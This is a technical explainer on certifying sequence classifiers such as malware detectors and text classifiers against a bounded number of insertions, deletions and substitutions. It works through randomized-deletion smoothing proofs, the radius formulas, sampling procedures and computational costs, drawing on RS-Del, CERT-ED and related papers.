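# Certifying sequence classifiers against a bounded number of insertions, deletions and substitutions

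## What an edit-distance certificate promises

A sequence classifier assigns a string of symbols of any length to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters, malware detectors that read the raw bytes of a program file, and models that sort news items by topic. Many are neural networks, and small, deliberate changes to an input can make a neural network misclassify it. An attacker may only have to add bytes that don't affect how malware behaves to get it past a detector. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

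Many defences against adversarial attacks are supported only by testing. Their designers try the attacks they know and report that most of them fail. This approach has a poor record. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) notes that other researchers broke six of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 before the conference took place, and that another thirteen defences were broken shortly afterwards. A robustness certificate replaces testing with a proof that, for a given input, no change of a stated kind and size can alter the classifier's answer, however the attacker searches for one. In an edit-distance certificate, the changes are insertions, deletions and substitutions, and the size is the number of them.

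### Counting edits

A sequence is a finite string of elements from a finite set, such as the 256 possible values of a byte. An edit inserts one element, deletes one, or substitutes one for another. Whoever states the guarantee chooses what counts as one element (the edit unit), such as a byte, a machine instruction, a character or a word. Replacing a ten-letter word with another of the same length takes one edit if the unit is the word and up to ten if it is the character. Typing a space into the middle of "money" is one character edit but two word edits, because it changes "money" to "mon" and inserts a new word, "ey". A guarantee against three edits therefore means little unless the unit is known.

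*RS-Del* (Huang and colleagues) mostly counts edits in bytes, but it also counts them in whole machine instructions, which it recovers from program code with a tool called a disassembler. For text, *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) splits at white space and counts edits in words. These words are the units the attacker edits, and the classifier may split the text differently.

The Levenshtein distance between two sequences is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. Levenshtein (1965), in *Binary codes capable of correcting deletions, insertions, and reversals*, introduced it for error-correcting codes. One can compute it from the front. If the first units of the two sequences agree, drop both and carry on with the rest. If they differ, pay for one edit and take the cheapest way to continue. With a and b for the two first units and S and T for what follows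 them, the rule is

d(aS, bT) = 1 + min{ d(S, bT), d(aS, T), d(S, T) },

where the three options stand for a deletion, an insertion and a substitution. Once one sequence runs out, the distance is the number of units left in the other.

When characters are the unit, the edit distance between "money" and "m0neys" is 2. Substituting the digit "0" for the letter "o" and inserting an "s" at the end turns the first string into the second. A single edit is not enough, because the second string is longer, so the edit would have to be an insertion, and an insertion cannot remove the "o".

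### Why a Hamming certificate does not cover insertions

Earlier work on certificates for discrete data mostly used the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. It counts only substitutions. A certificate based on it does not cover an attacker who inserts even one unit, because the Hamming distance is undefined for sequences of different lengths.

Even when edits leave the length unchanged, the Hamming distance can be much larger than the number of edits. Moving the exclamation mark in "money!" to the front gives "!money". This takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion, but changes the character at all six positions, so the Hamming distance is 6. In a file of 10,000 bytes, inserting one byte at the start and dropping one from the end shifts everything in between, and the Hamming distance can come close to 10,000. A certificate against a hundred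 substitutions would then not cover these two edits. This matters in practice because published attacks on text classifiers do insert words, and Huang and colleagues point out in *CERT-ED* that one inserted word voids any certificate that covers only substitutions.

A Levenshtein certificate of radius r covers everything that a Hamming certificate of the same radius covers, because substitutions are edits and so every sequence within Hamming distance r of an input is also within Levenshtein distance r of it. The Levenshtein certificate also covers sequences produced by up to r edits that include insertions or deletions.

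### The certificate and its radius

The ball of radius r around an input x is the set of all sequences, of whatever length, within Levenshtein distance r of x. Write f for the classifier. A certificate of radius r at x is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r.

The certified radius at x is the largest r for which the method can supply that proof. It depends on the input, so the same classifier can have a certified radius of 6 for one message and 0 for another.

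A deployed classifier receives a message that someone may already have altered, and the certifier works on that message, not the original. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes this as the standard use of a certificate. It is valid here because Levenshtein distance is symmetric. If the attacker made at most r edits, the original is within distance r of the received message, so a certificate of radius r guarantees that the classifier gives both the same answer. The symmetry does not hold if the attacker can only insert. Undoing insertions takes deletions, so the certificate for the received message would have to cover deletions.

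*CERT-ED* gives a real example, a message from a public collection of spam that is certified as "spam" with radius 3. An attack program called Clare had inserted words into the same message to make an unprotected model misclassify it. Clare's version is 2 edits away from the original, so the certificate guarantees that the certified classifier labels it spam too, even if nobody runs the classifier on it.

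A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses. If the classifier is confidently wrong at x, it gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball. The ball may also contain sequences that deserve a different answer. For example, "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are each one word away from "He likes cat", so a sentiment classifier with a certificate of radius 1 at "He likes cat" must misclassify at least one neighbour, as *RS-Del* (Huang and colleagues) notes. A large radius in words is therefore not always desirable for short texts.

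A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that it classifies correctly. Its certified accuracy at radius r, which some papers call verified accuracy, is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Both measures are needed because a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but useless. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) reports a clean accuracy of 74.80% for a small character-level network on AG-News, a standard set of news items sorted by topic. The network's certified accuracy was 38.80% at one edit and 13.93% at two.

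### Proving less than is true

Running the classifier on every sequence in the ball gives a certificate, but this is practical only at the smallest radii. Each byte in a program file can take 255 other values, so substitutions at any 128 chosen positions produce 255^128 different files, about 10^308, all within radius 128 of the original. Insertions, deletions and other choices of position add many more. Huang and colleagues, who give this lower bound in *RS-Del*, certify the same radius for some files with a few thousand runs of the classifier. Exhaustive checking does work for a single edit in a short text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had at most 85,686 neighbours to check for an AG-News item, which took about 29 seconds per item on average for the network just described, but they ran out of time at two edits.

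Practical certifiers therefore do not prove every radius that holds. A certifier is sound if everything it certifies is true. A sound certifier is also complete if, whenever it cannot certify a radius, it can produce a sequence within that radius that changes the classifier's answer. Completeness requires a lot of computation even for inputs of fixed size. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that complete verification of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general algorithm for it is known. The edit-distance certificates developed since 2023 are sound but incomplete, so a certified radius of 0 means that the method found no proof, not that an attack exists.

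An incomplete method fails to certify some robust items, and the number is usually unknown because no one knows which items are robust. For single edits on AG-News, an exhaustive check can identify them. Over the first 1,000 test items, averaged across three trained networks, the classifier was right on an item and all its one-edit neighbours in 62.07% of cases. The method certified 38.80%. So for about 23% of items, no single edit could change a correct answer, but the method failed to prove it.

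Attacks, by contrast, overestimate robustness. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the Charmer attack on the same networks and measured 62.20% accuracy at one edit, slightly above the true figure because the attack missed a few edits that would have worked. A classifier's real robustness lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the best known attack. At two edits, where there is no exhaustive check, those limits were 13.93% and 46.47%. A reader who sees only the lower figure could easily think the network is far more fragile than it is.

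### Certain and probable certificates

The survey *SoK* (2020) sorts verification methods first by whether they are complete and then by whether they are deterministic or probabilistic. Of the two ways of certifying against edits, one is deterministic and the other is probabilistic.

A deterministic certificate is calculated directly from the network's weights and the input. The same input always yields the same radius, and if the mathematics is right, the radius is valid without exception. A probabilistic certificate depends on a quantity that the certifier estimates from random samples. Because the samples may be unrepresentative, the certificate holds only with probability at least 1 − α, where the user sets α in advance. *CERT-ED* uses 95% confidence (α = 0.05). A smaller α requires more samples or a smaller radius.

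That 5% is the maximum chance that the certifier's random sampling leads it to issue an invalid radius, not the chance that an attack succeeds. Once a radius is issued, either it is valid and every attack within it fails, or the sampling went wrong and some attack within it may succeed. For a thousand inputs certified at α = 0.05, the guarantee allows up to 50 invalid radii on average. The actual number may be much lower, because an unlucky estimate need not produce an invalid radius when the rest of the proof is conservative.

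An edit-distance certificate applies to each input separately. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a guarantee that takes less computation but bounds only the average rate, over future inputs, at which the certifier approves a prediction that an attacker has flipped. It guarantees nothing about any particular input or class of inputs.

### Two routes to a proof

In the first route, the certifier makes many copies of the input and deletes units from each at random. An ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, labels each shortened copy, and the class with the most votes becomes the answer. This whole procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it, not to the base classifier. Two sequences that are a few edits apart have many shortened copies in common, so their vote shares must be similar. If a class wins by a large enough margin on one sequence, it must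 also win on the other. Although the certifier only deletes units, the certificate also covers insertions and substitutions. The certificate is probabilistic because the certifier can only estimate the vote from a sample.

Huang and colleagues proposed the method in *RS-Del* (2023) and tested it on malware detectors that read bytes. Some of the same researchers applied it to text in *CERT-ED* (2024) and extended the text certificate to more than two classes by using the runner-up's share of the vote. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the input. Voting works with any base classifier because the certifier uses only the classifier's outputs.

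The second route uses the classifier's internal structure. A neural network gives each class a score and picks the highest, and the margin is the predicted class's lead over a rival. Suppose we can prove that a single edit, anywhere in any text, changes the margin by at most 2. If the margin over the closest rival is 5, two edits leave it at 1 or more, so the prediction stands, but a third might overturn it. The certified radius is therefore 2. An upper limit of this kind on how fast a function can change is called a Lipschitz constant. Researchers working on images had used such constants for years, with distances suited to pixels. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, at EPFL in Lausanne and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, derived the first one for Levenshtein distance in 2025. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide a small window along the text, and counts edits in characters.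 The certificate is deterministic and takes a single run of the network, but the proof depends on how the network is built and does not carry over to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

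## Why random deletion protects against every kind of edit

Random deletion removes each unit of a sequence independently with the same probability, the deletion rate p_del. The remaining units keep their order. At a deletion rate of 0.9, a 200-word message shrinks to 20 words on average, and each run leaves a different selection. The certifier deletes the same units it uses to count edits, so a guarantee about word edits requires deleting whole words, and a guarantee about machine-instruction edits requires deleting whole instructions.

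Call the set of positions that a run deletes its deletion pattern. A sequence of n units has 2^n patterns, and each pattern that keeps k units has probability

p_del^(n − k) · (1 − p_del)^k.

Two patterns can leave the same copy. Deleting either "a" from "aab", for example, leaves "ab".

A class's vote share is the probability that the base classifier picks it on a random copy. The proof treats the winning share, μ, as known. Computing μ exactly would require going through 2^200 deletion patterns, which is infeasible, but a cautious underestimate from a sample can replace it because a smaller μ never gives a larger radius.

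Random deletion can protect against insertions and substitutions as well as deletions. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues call it a misconception that the random noise has to match the attack. The proof only needs two sequences a few edits apart to produce similar distributions of copies. Deletion can do this even for sequences of different lengths because, as Huang and colleagues point out in *AdaptDel*, it can reduce both to the same shorter sequence. Substitution alone never changes a sequence's length, so it could not turn a five-unit sequence and a six-unit sequence into the same copy.

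### Substitutions alone

The argument is simplest when the attacker only substitutes. Let x be the sequence that the classifier receives and x′ another sequence of the same length that differs from it at r positions. Apply the same deletion pattern to both. If the pattern deletes all r of those positions, the shortened sequences are identical, and the base classifier gives them the same label. Each position is deleted independently with probability p_del, so the probability that all r are deleted is p_del^r.

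In the remaining runs at least one changed unit survives, and the two votes may differ. These runs have total probability 1 − p_del^r. Even if the predicted class lost every one of them, its share on x′, written μ′, would satisfy

μ′ ≥ μ − (1 − p_del^r).

At a deletion rate of 0.9, deleting the same positions from "money" and "m0ney" removes the second character in 90% of runs and leaves identical copies. No class's vote share can therefore differ by more than 10 percentage points between the two. With three substitutions, the copies are identical in 72.9% of runs, so a class with 98% of the vote on the original x keeps at least 70.9% on the edited x′, which is still a majority.

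This bound doesn't depend on the length of the sequence or the position of the edits, but it depends heavily on the deletion rate. At a rate of 0.5, a single substitution could shift half of the vote, and the bound would be almost useless. A strong guarantee therefore requires a high deletion rate, and a base classifier that can still recognise the class from the small part of the input that remains.

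Applying the same deletion pattern to both sequences no longer works once the attacker inserts a unit. Everything after the insertion shifts by one place, so deleting position 40 in both sequences removes different units. The proof needs another way to pair the patterns.

### Why the usual proof is out of reach

Randomized smoothing methods add random noise to an input and take a vote. Most of them share a standard proof, which uses only one fact about the base classifier: the predicted class's vote share μ on x. Among all classifiers with that share, the proof considers the one that gives the predicted class the smallest share on x′. If the class still wins the vote in this worst case, the prediction is safe.

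The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies the worst case. The worst classifier votes for the predicted class on the copies with the lowest ratio of probability under x′ to probability under x, added in increasing order of that ratio until their total probability under x reaches μ. For images with Gaussian noise, these copies all lie on one side of a flat boundary, so the calculation is short.

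With deletion, the probability of a copy depends on how many deletion patterns produce it, and that number can be enormous for a short copy of a long file. To find the true minimum of μ′, the certifier would have to count these patterns for every copy, in both sequences, and repeat this for every x′ in the ball. Huang and colleagues judged this infeasible. *RS-Del* instead derives a lower bound on μ′ that may be smaller than the true minimum, which keeps the certificate sound but can shorten its radius.

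### Matching patterns through a common subsequence

The proof uses the longest common subsequence of x and x′, which is the longest sequence that deletions alone can produce from both. Suppose the classifier receives "m0neys" and the original may have been "money". Their longest common subsequence is "mney", which leaves out "0" and "s" from the received string and "o" from the possible original.

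Some deletion patterns for x delete every unit outside the common subsequence, and perhaps some units inside it. Each of these patterns has exactly one partner for x′, the pattern that keeps the corresponding units. For example, deleting "m", "0" and "s" from "m0neys" leaves "ney", and so does deleting "m" and "o" from "money". Partners leave the same copy, so the base classifier gives both the same label.

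The two patterns do not have the same probability. At a deletion rate of 0.9, the pattern for "m0neys" deletes three characters and keeps three, which has probability 0.9³ × 0.1³ = 0.000729. The pattern for "money" deletes only two and has probability 0.9² × 0.1³ = 0.00081. In general, if |x| is the length of x, the partner's probability is larger or smaller by the factor

p_del^(|x′| − |x|).

When both sequences have the same deletion rate, this factor is the same for every pair, because the two members of a pair keep equal numbers of units and differ only in how many they delete. When the rate varies with the length of the text, as in *AdaptDel*, the factor also depends on how many units are kept, and the proof is longer.

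The next step is to find out how much of μ comes from patterns that have a partner. Let L be the length of the longest common subsequence. A pattern for x has a partner if it deletes all |x| − L units outside the subsequence, so these patterns have total probability p_del^(|x| − L). The other patterns have total probability 1 − p_del^(|x| − L). Even if all of them vote for the predicted class, the patterns with partners must still supply at least

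μ − 1 + p_del^(|x| − L)

of its vote share. The same votes reappear on x′, multiplied by the factor above. The patterns for x′ without a partner, such as those that keep the "o" in "money", can add votes for the class but cannot take any away. The proof counts them as zero, which gives

μ′ ≥ p_del^(|x′| − |x|) · (μ − 1 + p_del^(|x| − L)).

The appendix of *RS-Del* has a misprinted minus sign in front of the last power. The theorem in the main text has the correct plus sign.

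If "m0neys" has a vote share of 0.98 at a deletion rate of 0.9, the bound on the vote share for "money" is (0.98 − 1 + 0.9²) / 0.9, or about 0.878.

### From lengths to numbers of edits

The bound has to depend only on the number of edits, because x′ is unknown when the certificate is computed. Suppose the shortest way to turn x′ into x takes n_sub substitutions, n_ins insertions and n_del deletions. Only insertions and deletions change the length, so |x′| − |x| = n_del − n_ins.

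The units of x that no edit inserted or substituted all come from x′, and they stand in the same order there. They form a common subsequence, so at most n_sub + n_ins units of x lie outside the longest one. Substituting this into the bound gives

μ′ ≥ p_del^(n_del − n_ins) · (μ − 1 + p_del^(n_sub + n_ins)).

At most n_sub + n_ins units of the edited sequence lie outside the longest subsequence it shares with the original, although *RS-Del* states that exactly this many do. Turning "ab" into "ba" takes two substitutions, but the strings share a subsequence of length one, so only one unit of "ba" lies outside it. The certificate remains valid because fewer units outside the subsequence can only raise the bound.

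### Substitution is the worst case

An attacker with a budget of r edits can mix insertions, deletions and substitutions in any way, so the certificate has to hold for the worst mixture. According to the formula, that mixture is all substitutions.

Replacing one substitution with an insertion raises the guaranteed share, because it multiplies the factor in front of the brackets by 1/p_del and leaves the number of units inside them unchanged. Replacing a substitution with a deletion also raises it. Multiplied out, the formula is a positive power of p_del minus a term proportional to 1 − μ, and this replacement shrinks the subtracted term without changing the positive one. The guaranteed share is also higher with fewer than r edits, because p_del^r falls as r grows.

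For example, suppose the deletion rate is 0.9, the predicted class has 98% of the vote on x, and six edits turn x′ into x. The predicted class keeps at least 51.1% of the vote on x′ if all six edits are substitutions, 52.1% if they are deletions, and 96.2% if they are insertions.

A substitution does more damage than an insertion or a deletion because it leaves both the original sequence and the received input with a unit that is not in their common subsequence. An insertion leaves such a unit only in the received input, and a deletion leaves one only in the original.

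For every sequence within Levenshtein distance r, the guarantee is therefore

μ′ ≥ μ − 1 + p_del^r,

the same bound as in the simple argument about substitutions. Insertions and deletions needed a harder proof, but covering them does not shorten the radius.

### The radius and its ceiling

Let ν be the vote share that the predicted class needs to stay in front. With two classes and a simple majority, ν is 1/2. The prediction is safe as long as μ − 1 + p_del^r is at least ν. Solving for r gives the certified radius,

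r = floor( log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del ),

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The base of the logarithm makes no difference.

At a deletion rate of 0.9 and ν = 1/2, a vote share of 0.98 gives log 0.52 / log 0.9 = 6.2, so the radius is 6. A vote share of 0.80 gives log 0.70 / log 0.9 = 3.4, so the radius is 3. A class with 55% of the vote wins but has a certified radius of 0.

Solving the formula for the vote share gives the minimum that each radius requires. At the same deletion rate, a radius of 1 requires 60% of the vote, a radius of 2 requires 69%, a radius of 3 requires 77.1%, and a radius of 6 requires 96.9%. A radius of 7 would require 102.2%, so no input can be certified at that radius.

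This ceiling exists for every deletion rate. Setting μ = 1 in the formula gives

largest radius = floor( log ν / log p_del ).

With ν = 1/2, the ceiling is the largest number of edits for which random deletion has at least a 50% chance of removing every changed unit. The table gives this ceiling for the deletion rates in *RS-Del*.

| Deletion rate | Units kept per 1,000, on average | Largest possible radius |
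|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 6 |
| 95% | 50 | 13 |
| 97% | 30 | 22 |
| 99% | 10 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 692 |

The ceiling is roughly 0.69 divided by the share of units kept, so doubling it means halving that share. Although the ceiling does not depend on input length, longer inputs keep more units on average. At a deletion rate of 99%, a 40-word news item usually loses every word, while a file of one million bytes keeps about 10,000 bytes. Radii above 100 are therefore realistic for program files but not for short texts.

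### Moving the decision threshold

Malware authors want their files to pass as harmless, but few people gain from making a harmless file look malicious. A defender may therefore prefer a rule other than a simple majority, accepting a smaller radius for harmless files in return for a larger one for malicious files.

*RS-Del* allows this by giving each class y a decision threshold, η_y. The smoothed classifier subtracts the threshold from the class's vote share and returns the class with the largest result. With two classes, the share that y needs on a neighbouring sequence becomes

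ν_y = (1 + η_y − η_other) / 2.

Equal thresholds reduce the rule to a simple majority vote. If the two thresholds add up to 1, ν_y equals η_y. For example, with thresholds of 0.05 for "malicious" and 0.95 for "benign", a file is classified as malicious once 5% of the votes are for "malicious".

The same proof applies because μ − 1 + p_del^r is still a lower bound on the vote share, and only the threshold ν changes. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, a simple majority vote can certify at most 138 edits for either class. The 5% rule raises that limit to 597 for malicious files and lowers it to 10 for benign ones. If all of a file's copies are classified as malware, an attacker has to reduce the malicious share from 100% to below 5% to hide it, whereas a benign file with unanimous votes loses its label once slightly more than 5% of them change.

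For more than two classes, Huang and colleagues give a stricter value of ν whenever the thresholds differ. The two-class formula is also enough if η_other is the lowest threshold among the rival classes, because no rival can have more than 1 − μ′ of the vote.

### Attackers who can make only some kinds of edit

Some attackers can only insert, because removing or overwriting anything would break the program they want to hide. The bound in terms of n_sub, n_ins and n_del covers such cases. The formulas in the table come from setting the counts of the impossible edits to zero, finding the worst mixture of the rest, and solving for r. The table also gives examples at a deletion rate of 0.9 and ν = 1/2.

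| Edits that turn the possible original into the received input | Certified radius | μ = 0.98 | μ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions only | floor( log((1 − μ)/(1 − ν)) / log p_del ) | 30 | 8 |
| Deletions only | floor( log(ν/μ) / log p_del ) | 6 | 4 |
| Insertions and deletions | floor( log(ν/μ) / log p_del ) | 6 | 4 |
| Substitutions, alone or with other edits | floor( log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del ) | 6 | 3 |

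The formulas come from *RS-Del*, but the one for insertions and deletions together needs a condition that the paper does not state: the threshold ν must be at least 1/2. With a lower threshold, the insertions-only radius can be smaller than the deletions-only radius, so the certifier should take the smaller of the two. For example, at a deletion rate of 99.5%, with ν = 0.05 and half the votes for "malicious", the deletions-only formula gives 459 and the insertions-only formula gives 128, so a certificate that covers both kinds of edit cannot exceed 128 by this proof.

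The rows count edits from the possible original to the received input, as Huang and colleagues do in *CERT-ED*. "Insertions only" therefore means that the attacker has already inserted units into the received input, so every possible original is shorter.

Evaluators often want to answer the opposite question: how many units could an attacker insert into a clean test file x without changing the answer? The neighbours are longer than x, and turning one back into x takes deletions, so the deletions-only formula applies. For a vote share of 0.98, this formula gives a radius of 6, while using the insertions-only row would incorrectly give 30.

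It is easy to confuse the direction of the edits because the literature uses both. In its proof, *RS-Del* counts the edits that turn the altered sequence into x, the input that the classifier certifies. In its description of malware attacks, it counts the edits that turn x into the altered sequence, as *AdaptDel* does. The direction matters only for certificates that allow insertions without deletions, or deletions without insertions.

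**A unanimous vote.** If μ is exactly 1, the insertions-only formula has no upper limit. The bound on the vote share is

μ′ ≥ 1 − (1 − μ) / p_del^r,

and with μ = 1 it stays at 1 for every r. The reason is simple. If the attacker only inserted units, the original is a subsequence of the received input. Every shortened copy of the original is then also a possible copy of the received input. If the base classifier gives all of those the same label, it must give that label to every copy of the original, however many units the attacker added.

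A vote can be unanimous only for the class that the base classifier gives to an empty input, because random deletion can reduce any input to the empty sequence. For any other class, an input of n units has a vote share of at most 1 − p_del^n. With 100 units and a deletion rate of 0.9, this limits the insertions-only radius to 93. Some limit is unavoidable, because removing all 100 units leaves the empty sequence, which has a different label. Even if every vote in a finite sample agrees, the sample cannot prove that μ is exactly 1.

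### Where the proof is loose

The proof matches deletion patterns, but the base classifier receives only the copies those patterns leave. The proof counts a vote as lost whenever a changed unit survives, even if different deletions could have produced the same copy from the other sequence. This can considerably overstate the effect of an edit. For example, at a deletion rate of 0.9, a string of 100 "a"s and a string of 101 both leave runs of "a" with nearly the same distribution of lengths. No class's vote share can differ by more than about 1.3 percentage points between the two strings, but the proof allows a unanimous vote on the shorter string to fall by 10 points on the longer one.

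The certified radius has to hold for the worst neighbour, however, and for most texts the proof comes close to the best possible result there. Suppose the attacker adds r copies of a word that does not occur in x, and the base classifier votes for a rival class whenever it sees that word. The predicted class then keeps its votes only when all r added words disappear, so its share is exactly μ · p_del^r. Nothing in the value of μ rules out such a classifier. Hence no proof that relies only on the vote share can certify more than

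floor( log(ν/μ) / log p_del ),

apart from exact ties. This is the deletions-only formula again.

At a deletion rate of 0.9 and a vote share of 0.98, this limit and the certified radius are both 6, so a better proof alone could not certify a larger radius. At a vote share of 0.80, the certified radius is 3 and the limit is 4. The gap is slightly wider at larger radii: with a deletion rate of 0.995 and a vote share of 0.98, the certified radius is 130 and the limit is 134. For a unanimous vote the two formulas are identical, so a better proof alone cannot raise the maximum radii in the table of deletion rates. Raising them requires more information about the base classifier or a different kind of noise.

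This argument works only if some unit does not occur in the input. Such a unit is easy to find when the units are words, but a long program file may contain all 256 byte values. In that case, even a copy that keeps a changed byte can often also be produced from the unchanged file, because an identical byte is nearby. A sharper proof might give larger radii for such files, but nobody has found one that can be computed in reasonable time.

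Huang and colleagues offer a different reason to think their radii are nearly as large as possible, at least for substitutions. They compare deletion with randomized ablation, an earlier method that replaces a fixed share of the units with blanks. Ablation's certificate is provably the best possible for a given vote share. At equal rates and vote shares, the bound for deletion is never lower than the one for ablation. For six substitutions in a sequence of 100 units at a rate of 90%, p_del^r is 0.531, while the corresponding term for ablation is 0.522. But this is weak evidence that the deletion bound is tight. The base classifier can tell from the blanks where each surviving unit stood, and deletion removes that information. The best possible certificate for deletion could therefore be larger than the best one for ablation.

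With more than two classes, requiring a majority can also be stricter than necessary. If one class has 45% of the vote and no rival has more than 10%, the winner is well ahead, but the formula with ν = 1/2 certifies nothing. *CERT-ED* partly fixes this by also using the runner-up's share.

The largest gap probably arises because the proof must allow for a worst-case classifier that changes its vote whenever a single altered unit survives. A trained classifier may hardly react to one unfamiliar word among twenty, and its vote share will then fall much less than the bound permits. The certificate cannot account for this smaller drop, because the vote share on x does not show how the classifier reacts to words that x does not contain.

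## Running the vote and paying for it

The radius formula needs the vote share μ, which the certifier can only estimate. The procedure in *RS-Del* has five steps:

1. Train the base classifier on randomly shortened inputs. This happens once, before deployment.
2. Draw 1,000 shortened copies of the input, run the base classifier on each, and choose the class with the most votes, allowing for any decision thresholds.
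3. Draw 4,000 new copies and count the votes for that class.
4. From this count, compute a lower bound on μ that holds with 95% confidence (α = 0.05).
5. If the bound is below ν, the share that the class needs to stay in front, abstain. Otherwise put the bound into the radius formula in place of μ, and return the class and the radius.

The text studies, *CERT-ED* and *AdaptDel*, use the same numbers of copies.

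### Training on shortened inputs

A certificate is valid even if the base classifier was trained only on whole inputs, but it is unlikely to be useful. Heavy deletion leaves fragments with little grammar or program structure. A classifier that wasn't trained on such fragments may be little more accurate than chance, in which case the vote is close and the certified radius is small or zero.

It may also label almost every fragment "benign". The radii are then large, but the detector misses the malware.

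The remedy is to train the classifier on the kind of input it will have to judge. Each time an example comes up in training, the program deletes units at random and keeps the original label. Huang and colleagues train MalConv, a convolutional network that reads raw bytes, this way. In *CERT-ED* they fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, on shortened examples. For MalConv they keep at least 500 bytes of every training file, because training is otherwise unstable. This minimum applies only during training, so it does not affect the certificate.

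### Why the vote takes two samples

Suppose two classes each have a true vote share of exactly 50% on some input. For a class chosen in advance, a 95% lower bound exceeds the true share in at most 5% of samples. But if the certifier picks the winner and computes its bound from the same votes, the result is too high whenever either class's bound exceeds 50%, which happens in nearly 10% of samples. With more classes in a near tie, the error rate can be higher. Computing the bound from a second sample solves the problem because the class is already fixed when the new votes are drawn.

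With more than two classes, the certifier can also use an upper bound on the runner-up's share. It computes both bounds from the second sample, so *AdaptDel* allows each an error rate of α/2. The certifier doesn't need a third sample to identify the runner-up, because it takes the highest upper bound among all the rivals, which is never below the true runner-up's bound. Choosing the wrong rival by chance can therefore only make the result more cautious. If the two samples disagree about the winner, the text certifiers report the first sample's class with a radius of 0.

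### From a count of votes to a radius

The certifier uses the Clopper-Pearson lower bound. If k of n copies vote for the class, this bound is the true share p at which the chance of getting k or more votes would be exactly α, here 5%. With any smaller true share, that chance would be lower. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution, so it is valid for small samples too.

When all n copies agree, the chance of that result is pⁿ, and the bound is simply α^(1/n). For 4,000 copies and α = 0.05, it is 0.99925. At a deletion rate of 99.5% and ν = 1/2, the radius formula gives

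log(1.5 − 0.99925) / log 0.995 = 137.98,

which rounds down to 137. The ceiling of 138 requires a share of at least 0.99929, and another 226 unanimous copies would be enough to prove it.

Huang and colleagues report a median radius of 137 bytes at this deletion rate, which is the largest radius that can be proved with 4,000 copies. At least half of their test files therefore reached that maximum. The radius stays at 137 if up to six copies vote for the other class, and a seventh such vote lowers it to 136.

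The table shows how the radius depends on the second sample's size and vote split, again at a deletion rate of 99.5%, with ν = 1/2 and α = 0.05. The last row gives what the radius would be if the true share were known to equal the one in the heading.

| Copies in second sample | 100% of votes | 99% | 95% | 90% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 126 | 120 | 101 | 81 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 137 | 131 | 114 | 96 | 15 |
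| 4,000 | 137 | 133 | 117 | 99 | 18 |
| True share known | 138 | 134 | 119 | 101 | 21 |

Disagreement among the copies shortens the radius far more than sampling error does. With 4,000 copies, a 10% dissenting vote shortens it by 38 edits, whereas cutting the sample from 4,000 to 1,000 shortens it by at most three in any column.

At lower deletion rates the radii are small whole numbers, and even fewer copies can be enough. At a 90% deletion rate, a unanimous vote of 94 copies proves a radius of 6, which is the ceiling. A larger sample mainly helps when some copies disagree with the majority. With 4,000 copies, more than 100 can disagree without reducing that radius.

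If the certifier stops sampling copies as soon as the bound looks good, the 95% confidence no longer holds, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. Methods designed for early stopping keep the bound valid, and Zargarbashi and colleagues point to them as a further way to reduce computation.

With 4,000 copies and a simple majority rule, the certifier abstains if the chosen class gets less than about 51.3% of the second vote. Abstentions were rare in *RS-Del*. On the smaller of its two malware collections, the byte-level detector abstained on at most 0.2% of files at deletion rates up to 99.5%, and on 3.4% at 99.9%.

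The printed pseudocode compares the bound with the decision threshold η instead of ν. With both thresholds at zero, the default in the experiments, the printed test would never lead to an abstention, so Huang and colleagues must have meant ν.

The certified radius applies to the exact vote, but a deployed system estimates that vote from a sample. Some sequence inside the radius may give the class a true share of just over half, so the class could win or lose a vote of 1,000 copies of that sequence. An attacker who finds such a sequence can cause an abstention or sometimes a wrong answer. A wrong answer that also passes the check in the second sample is much less likely, since α limits its probability to 5%.

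### What the vote costs

A certificate takes 5,000 runs of the base classifier. A prediction without a radius needs only the first 1,000. Huang and colleagues used just 100 when they attacked their own detectors, to limit the computation.

Each run takes less compute with deletion because the copies are shorter. At a deletion rate of 90%, 5,000 copies contain about 500 times as many units as the original input, and at 99.5% about 25 times as many. Randomized ablation, the earlier method that masks units with blanks, leaves every copy at full length, so the classifier has to process 5,000 times as many units as the original input contains.

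In its appendices, *RS-Del* compares the two methods on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The prediction times are for a one-megabyte file, using 1,000 copies.

| Task | Deletion, 90% | Masking, 90% | Deletion, 99% | Masking, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the training data | 354 s | 1,692 s | 329 s | 1,788 s |
| Making the copies | 10.42 s | 15.29 s | 8.79 s | 15.60 s |
| Running the base classifier on them | 0.070 s | 0.352 s | 0.043 s | 0.352 s |

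The base classifier processes copies made by deletion five to eight times faster than copies made by masking. A whole prediction is only 1.5 to 1.8 times faster, because making the copies takes over 99% of the time. This bottleneck is largely due to the implementation, which makes the copies in a single process on the CPU. Huang and colleagues note that parallel processes or a GPU could speed this up. Training is about five times faster with deletion, although they describe the gain as an order of magnitude.

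On a computing cluster, deletion lost nearly all of its speed advantage over masking in training. One hundred passes through the data took 39 hours with deletion and 40 with masking, both at a rate of 95%. But the model stopped improving after about 50 passes with deletion, compared with 90 with masking. Training an unprotected model for 50 passes took 22 hours.

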